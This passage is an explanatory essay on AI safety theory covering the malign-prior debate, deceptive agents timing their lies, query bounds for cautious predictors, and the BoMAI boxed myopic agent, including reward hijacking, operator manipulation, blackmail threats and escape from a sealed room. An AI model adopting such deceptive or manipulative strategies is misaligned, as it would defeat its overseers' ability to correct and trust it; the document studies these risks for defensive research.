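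If a short honest program exists, a predictor that lists every program already gives it a high weight, so nobody has to separate it out. But the honest program may not be short. In Xu's scenario, agents who evolved inside a simulated universe do the clever compression in their minds. An honest program that used their compression would have to specify where in that universe the agents' real beliefs are and how to read them. The malign program doesn't need this extra information, because the agents want their forecasts to be read and will write them wherever the simplest output rule reads from. This is a reason to expect a gap in Christiano's direction, but it doesn't establish the gap's size.

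Kosoy made a version of the subroutine argument herself when she and Hubinger discussed trained systems. An agent that lies at a critical moment knows that it is lying, and knows which other hypothesis fits the data. So there should be an algorithm that forms beliefs as the agent does and abstains when it sees such an ambiguity, and Kosoy saw no reason for it to be much more complex than the liar. Hubinger replied with a toy model in which an honest agent and a deceptive one plan in the same way and differ only in their goals. Writing K for the length of the shortest description, he had

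K(honest agent) − K(deceptive agent) ≈ K(honest goal) − K(deceptive goal).

A deceptive agent's goal can be very short, since almost any goal gives an agent a reason to behave well for now, whereas an honest agent's goal has to specify everything the designers want. Kosoy answered that this explains how agents go wrong when deployment differs from training. In her proposal the two would not differ, because the system would train on synthetic worlds drawn from a prior, and realizability lets her treat the real world as another draw from it. A deceptive agent then couldn't tell when to stop behaving well. Hubinger doubted that anyone could keep a competitive system from distinguishing training from deployment. Kosoy also said that her proposed goal, which rewards accurate predictions and lets the system abstain when unsure, is not complicated. That seems right for a pure predictor, but even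 with a short goal, specifying what the system should predict adds complexity, and that is where simulators have their advantage.

Christiano thought Cohen's view was clearly wrong in the limit, where simple laws of physics give rise to agents who take over the universe they live in. He thought it was probably also wrong for smaller models, but said somebody should study that case more seriously. Cohen thought the route through a simulated universe might add meaningful overhead.

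Christiano also suggested to Cohen, as a fallback, that the honest model might be longer but not by much. Cohen said this was his next guess, and that he had been picturing normally distributed noise in the number of bits. The chance of a large gap in length would then depend on the size of the noise. If the gap has mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 bits, it exceeds 20 bits about 2 per cent of the time and practically never reaches 100. With a standard deviation of 100 bits, it exceeds 20 bits 42 per cent of the time and 100 bits 16 per cent of the time.

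Later in the thread, Cohen tried a reductio. If a malign hypothesis can end up with more weight than the true process that generated the data, then the same reasoning should apply if the data had come from that malign hypothesis instead. A second malign hypothesis should overtake the first, a third should overtake the second, and so on. Cohen left the conclusion unstated, but weights that add up to one can't keep rising, so the first step looks suspect. Christiano replied that the first malign hypothesis wins because its agents replace a bad simplicity prior with a better one and so find the truth sooner. He argued that they can make that improvement only once, so there is no reason for the overtaking to repeat. He did grant that different malign hypotheses might lead after a billion, a trillion, and a quadrillion observations.

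### When the agents would lie

A large ratio of malign weight to true weight is a serious problem only if many malign hypotheses make false predictions at different times. Christiano got his large number by padding one short program with spare bits. If the program is 100 bits shorter than the truth, padding it to the same length gives 2¹⁰⁰ versions that each weigh as much as the truth, but together they weigh only about as much as the original program did.

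The spare bits also have to change what the agents do. If the program never reads them, the result is 2¹⁰⁰ identical copies, which all lie at the same moment and are ruled out after one query. Christiano mentioned that the added bits could be useful. For example, if they alter the starting state of the simulated universe, the agents could find them and use them as a random number to decide when to act.

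Suppose there are a million malign hypotheses, each with as much weight as the true one. If half of the remaining malign hypotheses always make their malign predictions at the same time, 20 queries eliminate them all. If they do so in groups of a thousand, it takes about a thousand queries, and if each does so alone, it takes a million.

Cohen expected many malign agents to choose the same moments to lie, because some moments matter far more than others. He added that agents with different aims would need to make different false predictions, so they would not all back the same one. He therefore thought the relevant ratio should include only malign hypotheses whose agents would settle for a moderately important moment. Christiano doubted that this would shrink the ratio much. He argued that a competent agent would lie less than once in any feasible training run, and he did not believe that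 99 per cent of clever agents would crowd into a few moments where they were sure to be caught.

Cohen replied that the crowding needn't be a mistake. Spreading out the lies exhausts the humans' willingness to answer, which helps every malign hypothesis still waiting, but the one that lies is eliminated and gets none of the benefit. Spreading out is therefore a public good that no agent has a reason to supply. He compared the agents to competing firms, which drive prices down until no profit is left even though all would earn more at higher prices.

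Christiano thought the comparison failed. He imagined firms choosing which of many countries to sell in, with more countries than firms. If every firm enters the most attractive country, profits there disappear, and a firm does better in a less crowded one. Likewise, an agent who is 99.99 per cent certain of being discovered at the best moment should choose a less favourable moment when discovery is unlikely.

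He then put this as a bound. If people will answer only a billion queries, there are a billion competent malign hypotheses, and the game is zero-sum, the people must lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for a lie is worth. Otherwise some agent failed to use one of the billion best opportunities when it was unguarded. The agents can't be certain where the queries will fall, so he doubled the number of agents to two billion. At least one of the two billion best moments then has a query probability of a half or less, so the expected loss is at least half the value of the two-billionth-best opportunity. He called the argument not totally formal because it assumes that no single hypothesis has much influence on when the system queries.

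Cohen rejected that assumption. In his design the agents move first, and the imitator queries because one of them has dissented. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set, any lie triggers a query at that same step. The agents can work this out, since every observation they receive comes from a query. Those who see that α is low enough can only slightly shift the probabilities of actions the demonstrator might take anyway, or wait and hope that other agents exhaust the humans' willingness to answer queries.

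Cohen has the stronger argument as long as people keep answering queries, but Christiano's conclusion holds again once they stop. If a billion agents have each triggered a query and the operators refuse the next one, or raise α to avoid it, the next lie succeeds. The remaining dispute is whether the first billion would lie and trigger those queries. If they don't, all the malign hypotheses go on predicting accurately, which is what the users wanted. Cohen counted a long enough delay as a win, and he cared about the share of steps that need a query, not the total. A million queries over a billion decisions is a tenth of a per cent, but no realistic number of decisions would make 2¹⁰⁰ queries a small share.

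### Whether malign hypotheses could cooperate

Hubinger objected that Cohen's argument requires the deceptive hypotheses to be bad at coordinating, which he thought unlikely for capable agents. Cohen answered that they act once, with no causal contact. When two of them cooperate, a third that doesn't cooperate benefits just as much, and such hypotheses certainly exist, since anyone can write one down. A cooperator would therefore have to help everyone indiscriminately. Cohen thought no decision theory would recommend this, because even those that recommend cooperating with agents who reason as you do make that cooperation depend on what the others would choose.

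Hubinger pointed out that one can also write down cooperators, and suggested that they would eventually outcompete the rest. Cohen replied that a specially constructed hypothesis needs extra bits to describe, which lower its weight, unlike agents who arise naturally from simple physics. Cohen also argued that cooperators could outcompete the others only by getting a larger share of the gains, whereas they would tend to get less, just as people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen lose it to those who don't wait.

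Xu's hundred rival civilizations also coordinate without contact, but each expects a hundredth of the prize, whereas the volunteers in Cohen's game expect nothing. Another commenter suggested that the volunteers might still gain indirectly if their aims overlap. An agent might prefer to let another malign hypothesis seize control than to take a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so itself and a 99.9 per cent chance that the humans shut the experiment down. Cohen agreed that some agents would think this way, but expected them to carry much less weight, because a world run by a random stranger would probably contain little that any given agent values.

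His argument is strongest when a single lie eliminates a hypothesis, and he assumed that each malign hypothesis errs once. A hypothesis that gives probabilities can survive being caught. If it puts 99 per cent on a false answer, it loses about 6.6 bits of its lead each time the demonstrator contradicts it, so if it starts 100 bits ahead, it can force fifteen queries and still weigh slightly more than the true hypothesis. An agent with a long lead could therefore help the common effort a little without giving up its own chance. This multiplies the number of queries by only a modest factor, but it weakens the claim that no agent would ever volunteer.

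Kosoy's bound doesn't depend on any of this, but anyone who used Cohen's reasoning to plan for fewer queries would be relying on a prediction about the strategy of unknown minds.

### Whether a large ratio would mean that we live in a simulation

Kosoy at first thought that a very large ratio might not matter. If malign hypotheses outweigh the true one so heavily, she asked, doesn't that mean we live in a malign simulation and everything is hopeless anyway?

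She later split the idea into two cases, depending on whether the laws of our universe become much shorter when described as part of a malign simulation. If they don't, the malign hypotheses have no great advantage and ε/δ should be modest. If they do, we are almost certainly in such a simulation. We would then have bigger problems than the dangers of AI, partly because the simulators would probably shut the world off once they had what they wanted.

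Christiano didn't accept the link between the two sets of odds. He said that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer will probably reason about which parts of reality matter and concentrate on them, but that this is no reason to think reality itself works that way. The inference also requires the prior that people write into a machine to closely match their own beliefs. He saw many ways the written prior could be worse, such as failing to account for the special position of an important decision-maker, and attackers would exploit those flaws.

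Kosoy answered that a shorter description has more explanatory power. To shorten the laws of physics, a simulation hypothesis would have to do something like predict the values of physical constants, and the constants would be very unlikely to fit by coincidence if nobody was simulating us. She thought the two priors would only need to match well enough, just as any two reasonable programming languages give similar versions of the Solomonoff prior.

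She later added a note to the comment with the two cases, saying that she had been wrong. She explained why in another reply to Christiano. The two cases had considered only the laws of physics, but a malign simulation hypothesis can explain why an AI finds itself at a point so well suited to an attack, which makes the hypothesis's bridge rules much shorter. A malign hypothesis can therefore be much shorter than the true one without explaining anything about physics.

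A story in Kosoy's review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the difference. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being finds that the simulation hypothesis explains none of the world's laws especially well, but explains very well why the being is the one summoned and not a milkmaid, since simulators would want to deceive whoever holds such power. A milkmaid in the same world has much less reason to believe she is in a simulation. The weight of the hypothesis therefore depends on who is evaluating it, and a machine and its users could assign it very different odds after observing the same world.

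Her retraction means that people can't dismiss a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ on the ground that it would arise only in a world already lost, or infer that the ratio is small from their confidence that nobody is simulating them.

### Attempts to put a number on it since 2021

Christiano and Kosoy returned to the question in January 2022, in the comments on Xu's post. Christiano said that confidence thresholds stop working once the malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight, so an honest description has to come within about 30 bits of the best malign one. Kosoy thought a design without bridge rules would achieve this, because it would leave only the laws of physics to explain, and she couldn't see what a malign hypothesis would explain about them that the true one doesn't. She suspected that a theorem would guarantee that a machine and its user reach the same beliefs, but she hadn't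 proved it or stated it exactly.

By then Christiano also thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argued that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power poorly, which its designers should avoid anyway. Kosoy objected that attackers can influence a predictor that doesn't run them, because it can reason about what they would do.

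Another reviewer of the post hoped that the malign hypotheses would lose their influence if people trained the Solomonoff predictor for long enough before asking it anything. With enough observations, the predictor does as well as the best program in any computable world. Christiano replied that the agents in the malign hypotheses could choose to lie only on important decisions where no feedback arrives. Until then they predict as well as the true hypothesis does, so more data doesn't change the weight of the malign hypotheses relative to the true one.

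Xu guesses that agents who ignore unimportant decisions and unsuitable predictors gain 30 to 40 bits. If that were the malign hypotheses' whole advantage over the true one, the limit on queries would lie between about two billion and two trillion. But the comparison also has to include the bits needed to describe the agents' universe, which Xu guesses at 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits), and the bits the honest program needs to describe our universe and find the predictor in it, for which Xu gives no figure. The uncertainty in these terms is far larger than 30 to 40 bits, so it remains open whether the malign hypotheses outweigh the true one. And if Matolcsi is right that the argument doesn't need the Solomonoff prior, a more careful count of program lengths would settle only one version of the problem.

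LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place, has an index page called *Malign Prior Arguments* that lists ten posts on the subject, five of them from 2022 or later. One, by Charlie Steiner from August 2022, is titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." In the newest, from April 2025, Wyeth holds that the honest program's pointer can't be many bits longer than the simulators' laws. This comes close to a bound, since it would cap the gap at a small number of bits, but the number of queries doubles with each bit. By the table above, the queries would take a thousand people two minutes with a cap of 10 bits and four thousand years with a cap of 40.

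## The boxed myopic agent, BoMAI

The earlier designs ask a person for help when their hypotheses disagree, so how much help they need depends on how far malign hypotheses outweigh the true one. BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, acts on its single most probable hypothesis without checking whether the others agree. It is supposed to be safe because it is myopic, meaning that it maximizes reward only within the current episode, and its designers try to ensure that nothing it could do to the outside world would raise that reward.

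Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI to avoid a danger they call reward hijacking in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent that maximizes its reward over the rest of its existence does best by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward and disabling anyone who might interfere. They prove that BoMAI will probably lose any such ambition eventually, but they don't say when. Malign hypotheses came up when other researchers read an early version of the paper and asked what BoMAI would do if its best hypothesis contained agents.

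### A sealed room and a mentor

An episode consists of a fixed number of steps. At each step BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator might ask for a research proposal and reward BoMAI according to how promising it looks. The operator and the computer are in a sealed room with one door. When the operator presses the button to leave, BoMAI gets zero reward for all the remaining steps, and then the door opens. Anything BoMAI has printed can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize.

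This works only if the room is sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and explosives destroy everything if the pressure changes. They also consider whether someone outside could track the operator's movements from the neutrinos a human body absorbs, which is about one every few years. Cohen described a similar room in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), the forum post that announced the early version. One commenter thought the engineering was thorough but still wouldn't trust the room to hold a superintelligent AI, because nobody can rule out undiscovered channels.

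At the start of each episode, BoMAI finds the MAP world-model and plans the actions with the highest expected reward for that episode according to that model. Sometimes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions for an episode instead. The probability of this is a constant η times the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1. The expected information gain measures how far BoMAI expects its weights over worlds and over possible mentors to shift if the mentor runs the episode. If η is 0.1 and the expected gain is 2 nats, the mentor takes over with probability 20 per cent. Cohen wrote in the comments that an agent that explored by itself would have to try killing everyone, in case that was a "weird cheat code".

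Theorem 1 limits how often the mentor has to work. The expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities, over all episodes, is at most

η × H / (w(mentor) × w(world)),

where H is the entropy of the prior (its total initial uncertainty) and the two weights are the prior weights of the true mentor and the true world. The proof is short. In any episode, the expected information gain is at least the probability of exploring times the gain from exploring, which is at least the squared probability divided by η. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. This argument averages over all the worlds and mentors that BoMAI considers possible, and applying it to the real ones means dividing by their prior weights.

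The exploration probability therefore tends to zero, but the mentor may still be needed infinitely often, as with the pessimistic imitator's queries. The bound is also enormous for any realistic world. If the true world and true mentor each take 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 10⁶⁰² × η × H.

By Theorem 4, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than any given margin, however small, in only finitely many episodes. Both theorems assume realizability for the world and for the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that BoMAI will do far better than the mentor, because it draws every possible conclusion from its observations and no human does.

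### Two models of the same reward

BoMAI has no reason to influence the outside world if its world-model is correct. But it has to learn its world-model, and two models can agree on everything it has observed while giving it very different incentives.

In the first model, the reward for a step is the number the operator types. In the second, it is the number the computer's memory later holds for that step. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models have made identical forecasts in every episode, so their relative weight hasn't changed. But the second model gives BoMAI a reason to influence what happens after the door opens. It could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that ends with somebody overwriting the memory with perfect scores. A short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the overwriting changes the rewards for the current episode.

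A commenter on the forum post suggested that if episode 117 began badly, BoMAI might print something that causes people to run many copies of the episode with higher rewards, hoping that it is in one of the copies. Cohen replied that the ordinary world-models run each episode only once, but that a model could equate BoMAI's reward with the reward given to a randomly chosen copy of it. Such a model, like the memory model, would give BoMAI a reason to act through the operator after the door opens. BoMAI's myopia therefore depends on the model it uses to decide what counts as its reward.

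Christiano pointed out that the memory model can cause trouble only a finite number of times. If BoMAI acts on it and tampers with the memory, the two models predict different outcomes, and the wrong one loses weight. A theorem about the limit could therefore be proved without treating memory specially. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that doesn't rely on BoMAI trying dangerous plans and finding that they fail.

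### Charging for memory

The published remedy is a prior that penalizes models for using memory during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. For its own calculations it has one unbounded tape and one tape of ℓ cells. During an episode it can't move along the unbounded tape, so everything it works out between reading an action and writing the reward must fit in the ℓ cells. Between episodes it can use the unbounded tape freely but can't write output.

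The prior weight of a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The operator model needs only enough cells to simulate the room during the episode, because it can leave the outside world frozen and simulate it afterwards. The memory model has to compute what will happen outside, within the limited space, before it can write the reward.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the memory model needs 50 more cells than the operator model. The penalty is 0.1⁵⁰, which favors the operator model by a factor of 10⁵⁰, equivalent to about 166 bits of program length. If the memory model's program is 20 bits shorter, the operator model still leads by about 10⁴⁴ to one. If it is 200 bits shorter, the memory model leads by about 16 billion to one, and ordinary data won't change that, so the designers would have to choose a smaller β.

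The 2019 paper doesn't specify how the weight depends on the machine itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, fill this in. A Turing machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell. They therefore define a model's memory as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states, and make its weight proportional to

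β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² × N),

where N is the number of machines with S states. They prove that this prior has finite entropy, which Theorem 1 requires.

### The proof of eventual benignity

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its reward corresponds to a real-world feature that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the current episode. The reward the operator types is such a feature, but the number the memory will hold next week isn't, since those events could change it. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to seek power outside the room.

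The proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough while BoMAI follows its own policy needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world. The intuition is that tracking both the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone.

Theorem 5 then states that the probability that the MAP model is benign in every episode after some point tends to 1 as β tends to 0. The proof combines three facts:

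1. With probability 1, the MAP model eventually becomes accurate, to within any chosen margin, about everything that will happen under BoMAI's policy. This follows from an earlier theorem of Hutter's.
2. With high probability, if β is small enough, the MAP model eventually never uses more memory than the true model. The proof treats all the models that use more memory as one combined hypothesis. The chance that the data ever favour this hypothesis over the truth by a factor of c is at most 1/c, the same fair-game argument that keeps the true policy in the pessimistic imitator's top set. A small β gives the truth a lead of more than c at the start.
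3. By the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one.

Once the first two facts hold, a non-benign MAP model would have to use both more memory than the truth and no more than the truth, which is impossible.

The second step shows how small β may have to be. Suppose that, leaving memory aside, the prior gives the true model's program a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. All the models that use more memory than the true one then have a combined weight roughly β × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times its weight. For the proof to work with a probability of 99 per cent, β must be about 10⁻³⁰³. It must be this small because the proof assumes only that non-benign models need more memory, and the difference might be a single cell. If they always needed at least 50 extra cells, a β of about one in a million would be enough.

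A small β makes BoMAI slow to learn. At β = 10⁻³⁰³, each extra cell counts against a model as much as about 1,000 bits of evidence. A model of the room with a million more cells than a crude one would have to predict the data a billion bits better before BoMAI adopted it. A fast typist produces perhaps five bits a second, so the operator would need more than six years of nonstop typing to provide that much evidence, even if the crude model predicted nothing. Since w(world) is proportional to β^ℓ, a true model with a million cells also raises the limit on exploration in Theorem 1 by a factor of about 10 to the power 303 million.

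### From time to memory

The version that Cohen posted in 2019 had a different prior, which penalized computing time, and its setup included an antechamber for inducing amnesia. The proof relied on the Useless Computation Assumption, which Cohen made slightly stronger in May 2019, and the Natural Prior Assumption, which he renamed No Grue. ("Grue" is a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue.) By the time the paper appeared in February 2020, he had replaced both assumptions with the Space Requirements Assumption.

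The only measurements offered in support of the new assumption come from the September 2019 leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or walking on two legs. For each of ten tasks, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compared the width of its largest hidden layer with the number of variables that describe the task. The widths were between 8 and 24 units for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables.

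This is weak evidence, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Layer width is a crude measure of memory, and the two tasks with 24 variables differ fourfold in width although they are the same size by variable count. The tasks are also unrelated, whereas the assumption is about a model of the room compared with a model of the room plus something else. Cohen and colleagues said they had found no data on cases where one environment strictly contains another.

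### Simulated agents

Cohen offered cash prizes for comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The cryptographer Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for an objection about simulated aliens.

Dai noted that all known ways of simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer take exponential time. A prior that penalizes computing time would therefore rank the true physics low for a very long time. Meanwhile, the top model might be a simulated superintelligence that runs efficiently and predicts the operator with algorithms it has invented. At some point it could make BoMAI print something that takes control of the operator's mind, and then use the operator to take over our universe.

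Cohen replied by comparing two programs. Program A is the superintelligence's prediction algorithm alone. Program B simulates aliens who decide to run A, runs A, and later uses it for a treacherous turn. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower and loses to A. Dai answered that B may still be shorter, because writing out an algorithm that predicts a human efficiently could take far more bits than picking out a mind that has a reason to invent such an algorithm. If β is close enough to 1 for the true physics to win within a reasonable time, B's extra computing time hardly matters and the shorter program wins.

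He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet with no technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with some goal that requires going there, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer.

Christiano made the same point by counting bits. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to state, and a fast approximation of their effects takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program that contains the approximation needs N bits. A program that simulates scientists needs only about n bits, because the scientists can discover the laws and then work out the approximation. Cohen replied that a program that just does science is shorter than one that also deceives, a form of the subroutine argument that the two debated again in 2021. Christiano asked for a concrete method of searching for good approximations that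 is neither slower nor longer than every goal-directed agent. Cohen had none fully worked out, but he noted that many of the most useful algorithms people have found are short to describe.

Cohen also argued that life in a simulated universe would compute slowly, since its computers would run on top of the simulation. He was 75 per cent confident that the slowdown would be egregious, and 97 per cent confident that a simulated machine would take at least twice as long as a direct one. Christiano thought a small flaw in the simulated physics could let the inhabitants avoid the slowdown by writing code that runs directly on the underlying machine. That wouldn't work on every universal machine, and he agreed that designers could choose one where it doesn't, if that helped with safety.

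Christiano also found a fault in how the early prior measured complexity, which Cohen conceded. The prior penalized the computation needed to run a model but not the computation needed to write it down. If the true physics takes at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode and β is 0.999 per step, the penalty is a factor of about e to the power 10¹². A short program could avoid it by precomputing forecasts for the first few episodes, for every possible sequence of actions, and storing them in a table. The speed penalty would then have no effect until there had been more episodes than a program of moderate length could count to. Cohen changed the prior in response, and said there was perhaps a 20% chance that simulated agents would dominate the original version.

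They also disagreed about whether following one model is safer than averaging over all of them. Cohen argued that in a mixture, a group of malign models with a fiftieth of the weight might take over the world together, whereas only the leading model influences BoMAI. Christiano thought that in most possible universes the leading model would be a simulated agent. The earlier example fits his view, since its 980-bit malign program would lead from the start.

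The exchange was about a penalty on time. When the penalty is on memory, a model can run an entire simulated civilization on its unbounded tape between episodes, and this doesn't count against it. It has to freeze the civilization when an episode starts, but the inhabitants can first leave a compact forecasting program in the ℓ cells. The prior penalizes the size of this program. If the simulated scientists are better at compression than whoever designed the honest model, their program may need less memory than the honest model, and the Space Requirements Assumption would then be false. The assumption rests on the intuition that modeling extra parts of the world takes extra space, which doesn't apply here because the simulators do their work when space isn't penalized.

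A model can also meet the definition of "benign" while letting the simulators influence what BoMAI prints. Suppose the simulators forecast the operator's reward correctly for a few messages that the operator would like, and forecast zero for all the others. BoMAI prints one of the few, and the forecast comes true. BoMAI never tests the false forecasts for the other messages. The model's reward corresponds to a feature of the room ("the operator's reward if the message is on the list, and otherwise zero"), so the model meets the definition. The simulators can therefore choose which of several well-liked messages BoMAI prints, and they could choose the one that does the most for them once the operator leaves. Theorem 4 still ensures that BoMAI eventually earns as much as the mentor, so the simulators can't give up much reward to get the message they want.

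BoMAI's myopia doesn't help against malign hypotheses, because it limits only BoMAI's own goals. The agents inside its world-model can have goals that extend over any length of time.

Cohen had relied on the Natural Prior Assumption to exclude the simulated aliens, so when he dropped it, the Space Requirements Assumption also had to exclude them. A prior that penalizes computation more heavily might do better. Christiano suggested measuring the size of the circuit that produces the forecasts, so that a model gains nothing by computing an answer that could have been built in. He considered it an open question whether this avoids the problem. He saw good arguments that it would only when the prior ignores simplicity entirely and the penalty is large compared with the computation the true physics requires.

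### The episodes before the limit

Theorem 5 guarantees that BoMAI will eventually plan with benign models, but does not specify when. One commenter noted that the theorem is consistent with simulated aliens causing trouble any finite number of times. Their model loses weight each time it makes a false forecast, so they must eventually stop, unless something irreversible happens first.

The number of harmful episodes could be large. In Kosoy's threshold vote, a malign model that lies causes a query. In BoMAI, if that model has the highest weight, the agent acts on the lie and nobody intervenes. The next malign model then takes the lead and can do the same. If all the models are deterministic, this can happen up to ε/δ times before the true model leads, the same ratio that limits the number of queries in Kosoy's design.

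Dai asked whether anyone could calculate how long BoMAI would take to become safe. Cohen said he hadn't thought this through carefully but didn't think it would be impractically long. The paper argues informally that BoMAI would be safe much earlier than the theorem guarantees. BoMAI will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly in the first episodes. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough about that world to make dangerous plans there.

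That argument is plausible for reward hijacking, where the danger comes from BoMAI's own plans. It offers little protection from simulated agents, who can know a lot about the outside world even if BoMAI has not yet learned anything about it from its data. Dai made a similar objection to the paper's claim that "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious" (the draft he read used "benign" instead of "unambitious"). Cohen agreed that the claim would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control BoMAI in the meantime, but didn't believe they could.

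Cohen also suggested letting the mentor run all the early episodes, which would take BoMAI past the stage where the prior still favours models with bad incentives. But its forecasts about its own policy would remain untested until it started acting for itself, so it still might not be benign for a period. He argued that during this period BoMAI would be dangerous only if it was confused, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. If the leading model were malign, BoMAI would be confused in this sense, but it would be misled by agents who were not confused themselves.

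The same discussion covered how to set β, since nobody can safely find the right value by trial and error. Dai thought there might be no value at which BoMAI is both safe and capable enough to answer hard questions. Cohen proposed starting with a very strong penalty, which would make BoMAI useless but harmless. Once the operators had collected enough data for human-level performance, they would exclude models that compute less than some minimum per episode, and raise the minimum in small steps until BoMAI performed well. This assumes that a malign model always needs more computing than its honest counterpart, by at least some fixed factor, which Dai and Christiano disputed.

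### Convincing the operator

Even a perfectly unambitious BoMAI has a reason to mislead its operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it will look for convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Christiano thought this was the main obstacle to using BoMAI for anything important, because its owners would fall behind people whose AI advisers gave answers that worked. Another commenter concluded that BoMAI could never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator.

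Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI will answer "no" even when the truth is "yes", because "yes" makes the operator leave and ends the rewards. Dai also objected to calling the agent "benign" when it would hack the operator's mind if it could, and Cohen replaced "benign" with "unambitious" in the paper's title.

Cohen's main reply was that a deceptive answer isn't a catastrophe, so people can try again. If a proposed cancer treatment turns out not to work, the researchers return to the room knowing more. They can also ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. He suggested adding a second person who watches the operator for signs of hypnosis and can end the episode.

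Dai doubted that repeated attempts would be safe, because if BoMAI has many ways of manipulating people and a few are catastrophic, blocking each one as it appears makes BoMAI more likely to reach a catastrophic one. He was particularly worried about persuasive but bad ideas that the operator would carry out of the room and spread. With long enough episodes and answers, he thought it over 90 per cent likely that BoMAI's best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it. Cohen answered that BoMAI would be trying only to please the operator, so an idea that also happened to ruin civilization would be a surprising coincidence. As argued above, it wouldn't be a coincidence if simulated agents were choosing among the messages that please the operator.

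Cohen and colleagues treat blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside its box unless the operator gives it maximum reward. They argue that the threat would be weak because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can prevent the damage by doing nothing.

The 2021 paper describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. In the first, two agents in the room debate a yes-or-no question in front of the operator. One gets the reward if the operator decides "yes", and the other if the operator decides "no". Both lose if the door opens early, so neither has a reason to influence the world outside. This variant is based on *AI Safety via Debate*, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, and depends on false arguments being harder to defend than to expose. In the forum discussion,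 neither Dai nor Cohen could find an argument in the debate paper for a similar claim about manipulation.

The second variant replaces reward with a test of the operator's knowledge. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of an event and types a probability for it. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability that the operator gave to what actually happens. If the event occurs, the agent scores −0.22 if the operator said 80 per cent and −0.69 if the operator said 50 per cent. So the agent does best by telling the operator things that improve their predictions. Cohen considered a similar idea before settling on BoMAI. He noted that if the operator's knowledge of economics had more gaps, such an agent might talk about economics when asked how to cure cancer.

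During the episode nobody knows whether the event will occur, so the agent has to estimate this itself. Cohen and colleagues have it predict the future log of resolved events by ordinary Bayesian sequence prediction, and they treat the log as independent of the agent's actions so that the agent has no reason to rig the results. But Christiano's original argument was about exactly this kind of predictor, an ordinary Bayesian one whose forecasts guide important decisions. If malign hypotheses have most of the weight, they can forecast that an event will happen when it won't, and the agent will then do its best to convince the operator that it will.

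## Infra-Bayesian learners, which need not contain the true hypothesis

The proofs behind the threshold vote, the pessimistic imitator and BoMAI all assume realizability, which is hard to satisfy when the predictor is part of the world it predicts. In late 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that weakens this assumption. Its hypotheses can be true while describing only some features of the world.

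### A predictor smaller than its world

A predictor has to work with every hypothesis on its list, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the predictor itself. A world that contains the predictor takes at least as much computation as the predictor, so the list can't include an exact model of that world. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy compared this to the paradoxes of self-reference, since a person who hears a prediction of what they will do can do the opposite. She said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because they give probability one to a list of hypotheses that take little computation.

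The trouble also arises between learners of similar power. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. Even if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob may learn a strategy that does well against the whole class but lies outside it, which Alice has ruled out.

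A reader of the essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without running it. Suppose a hidden rule gives each network a number, either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can tell the rules apart by asking about a network of 50 points that are all connected, where the answer is 50 under the first rule and 1 under the second. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that any list of hypotheses that people can write down and a machine can learn from is extremely unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

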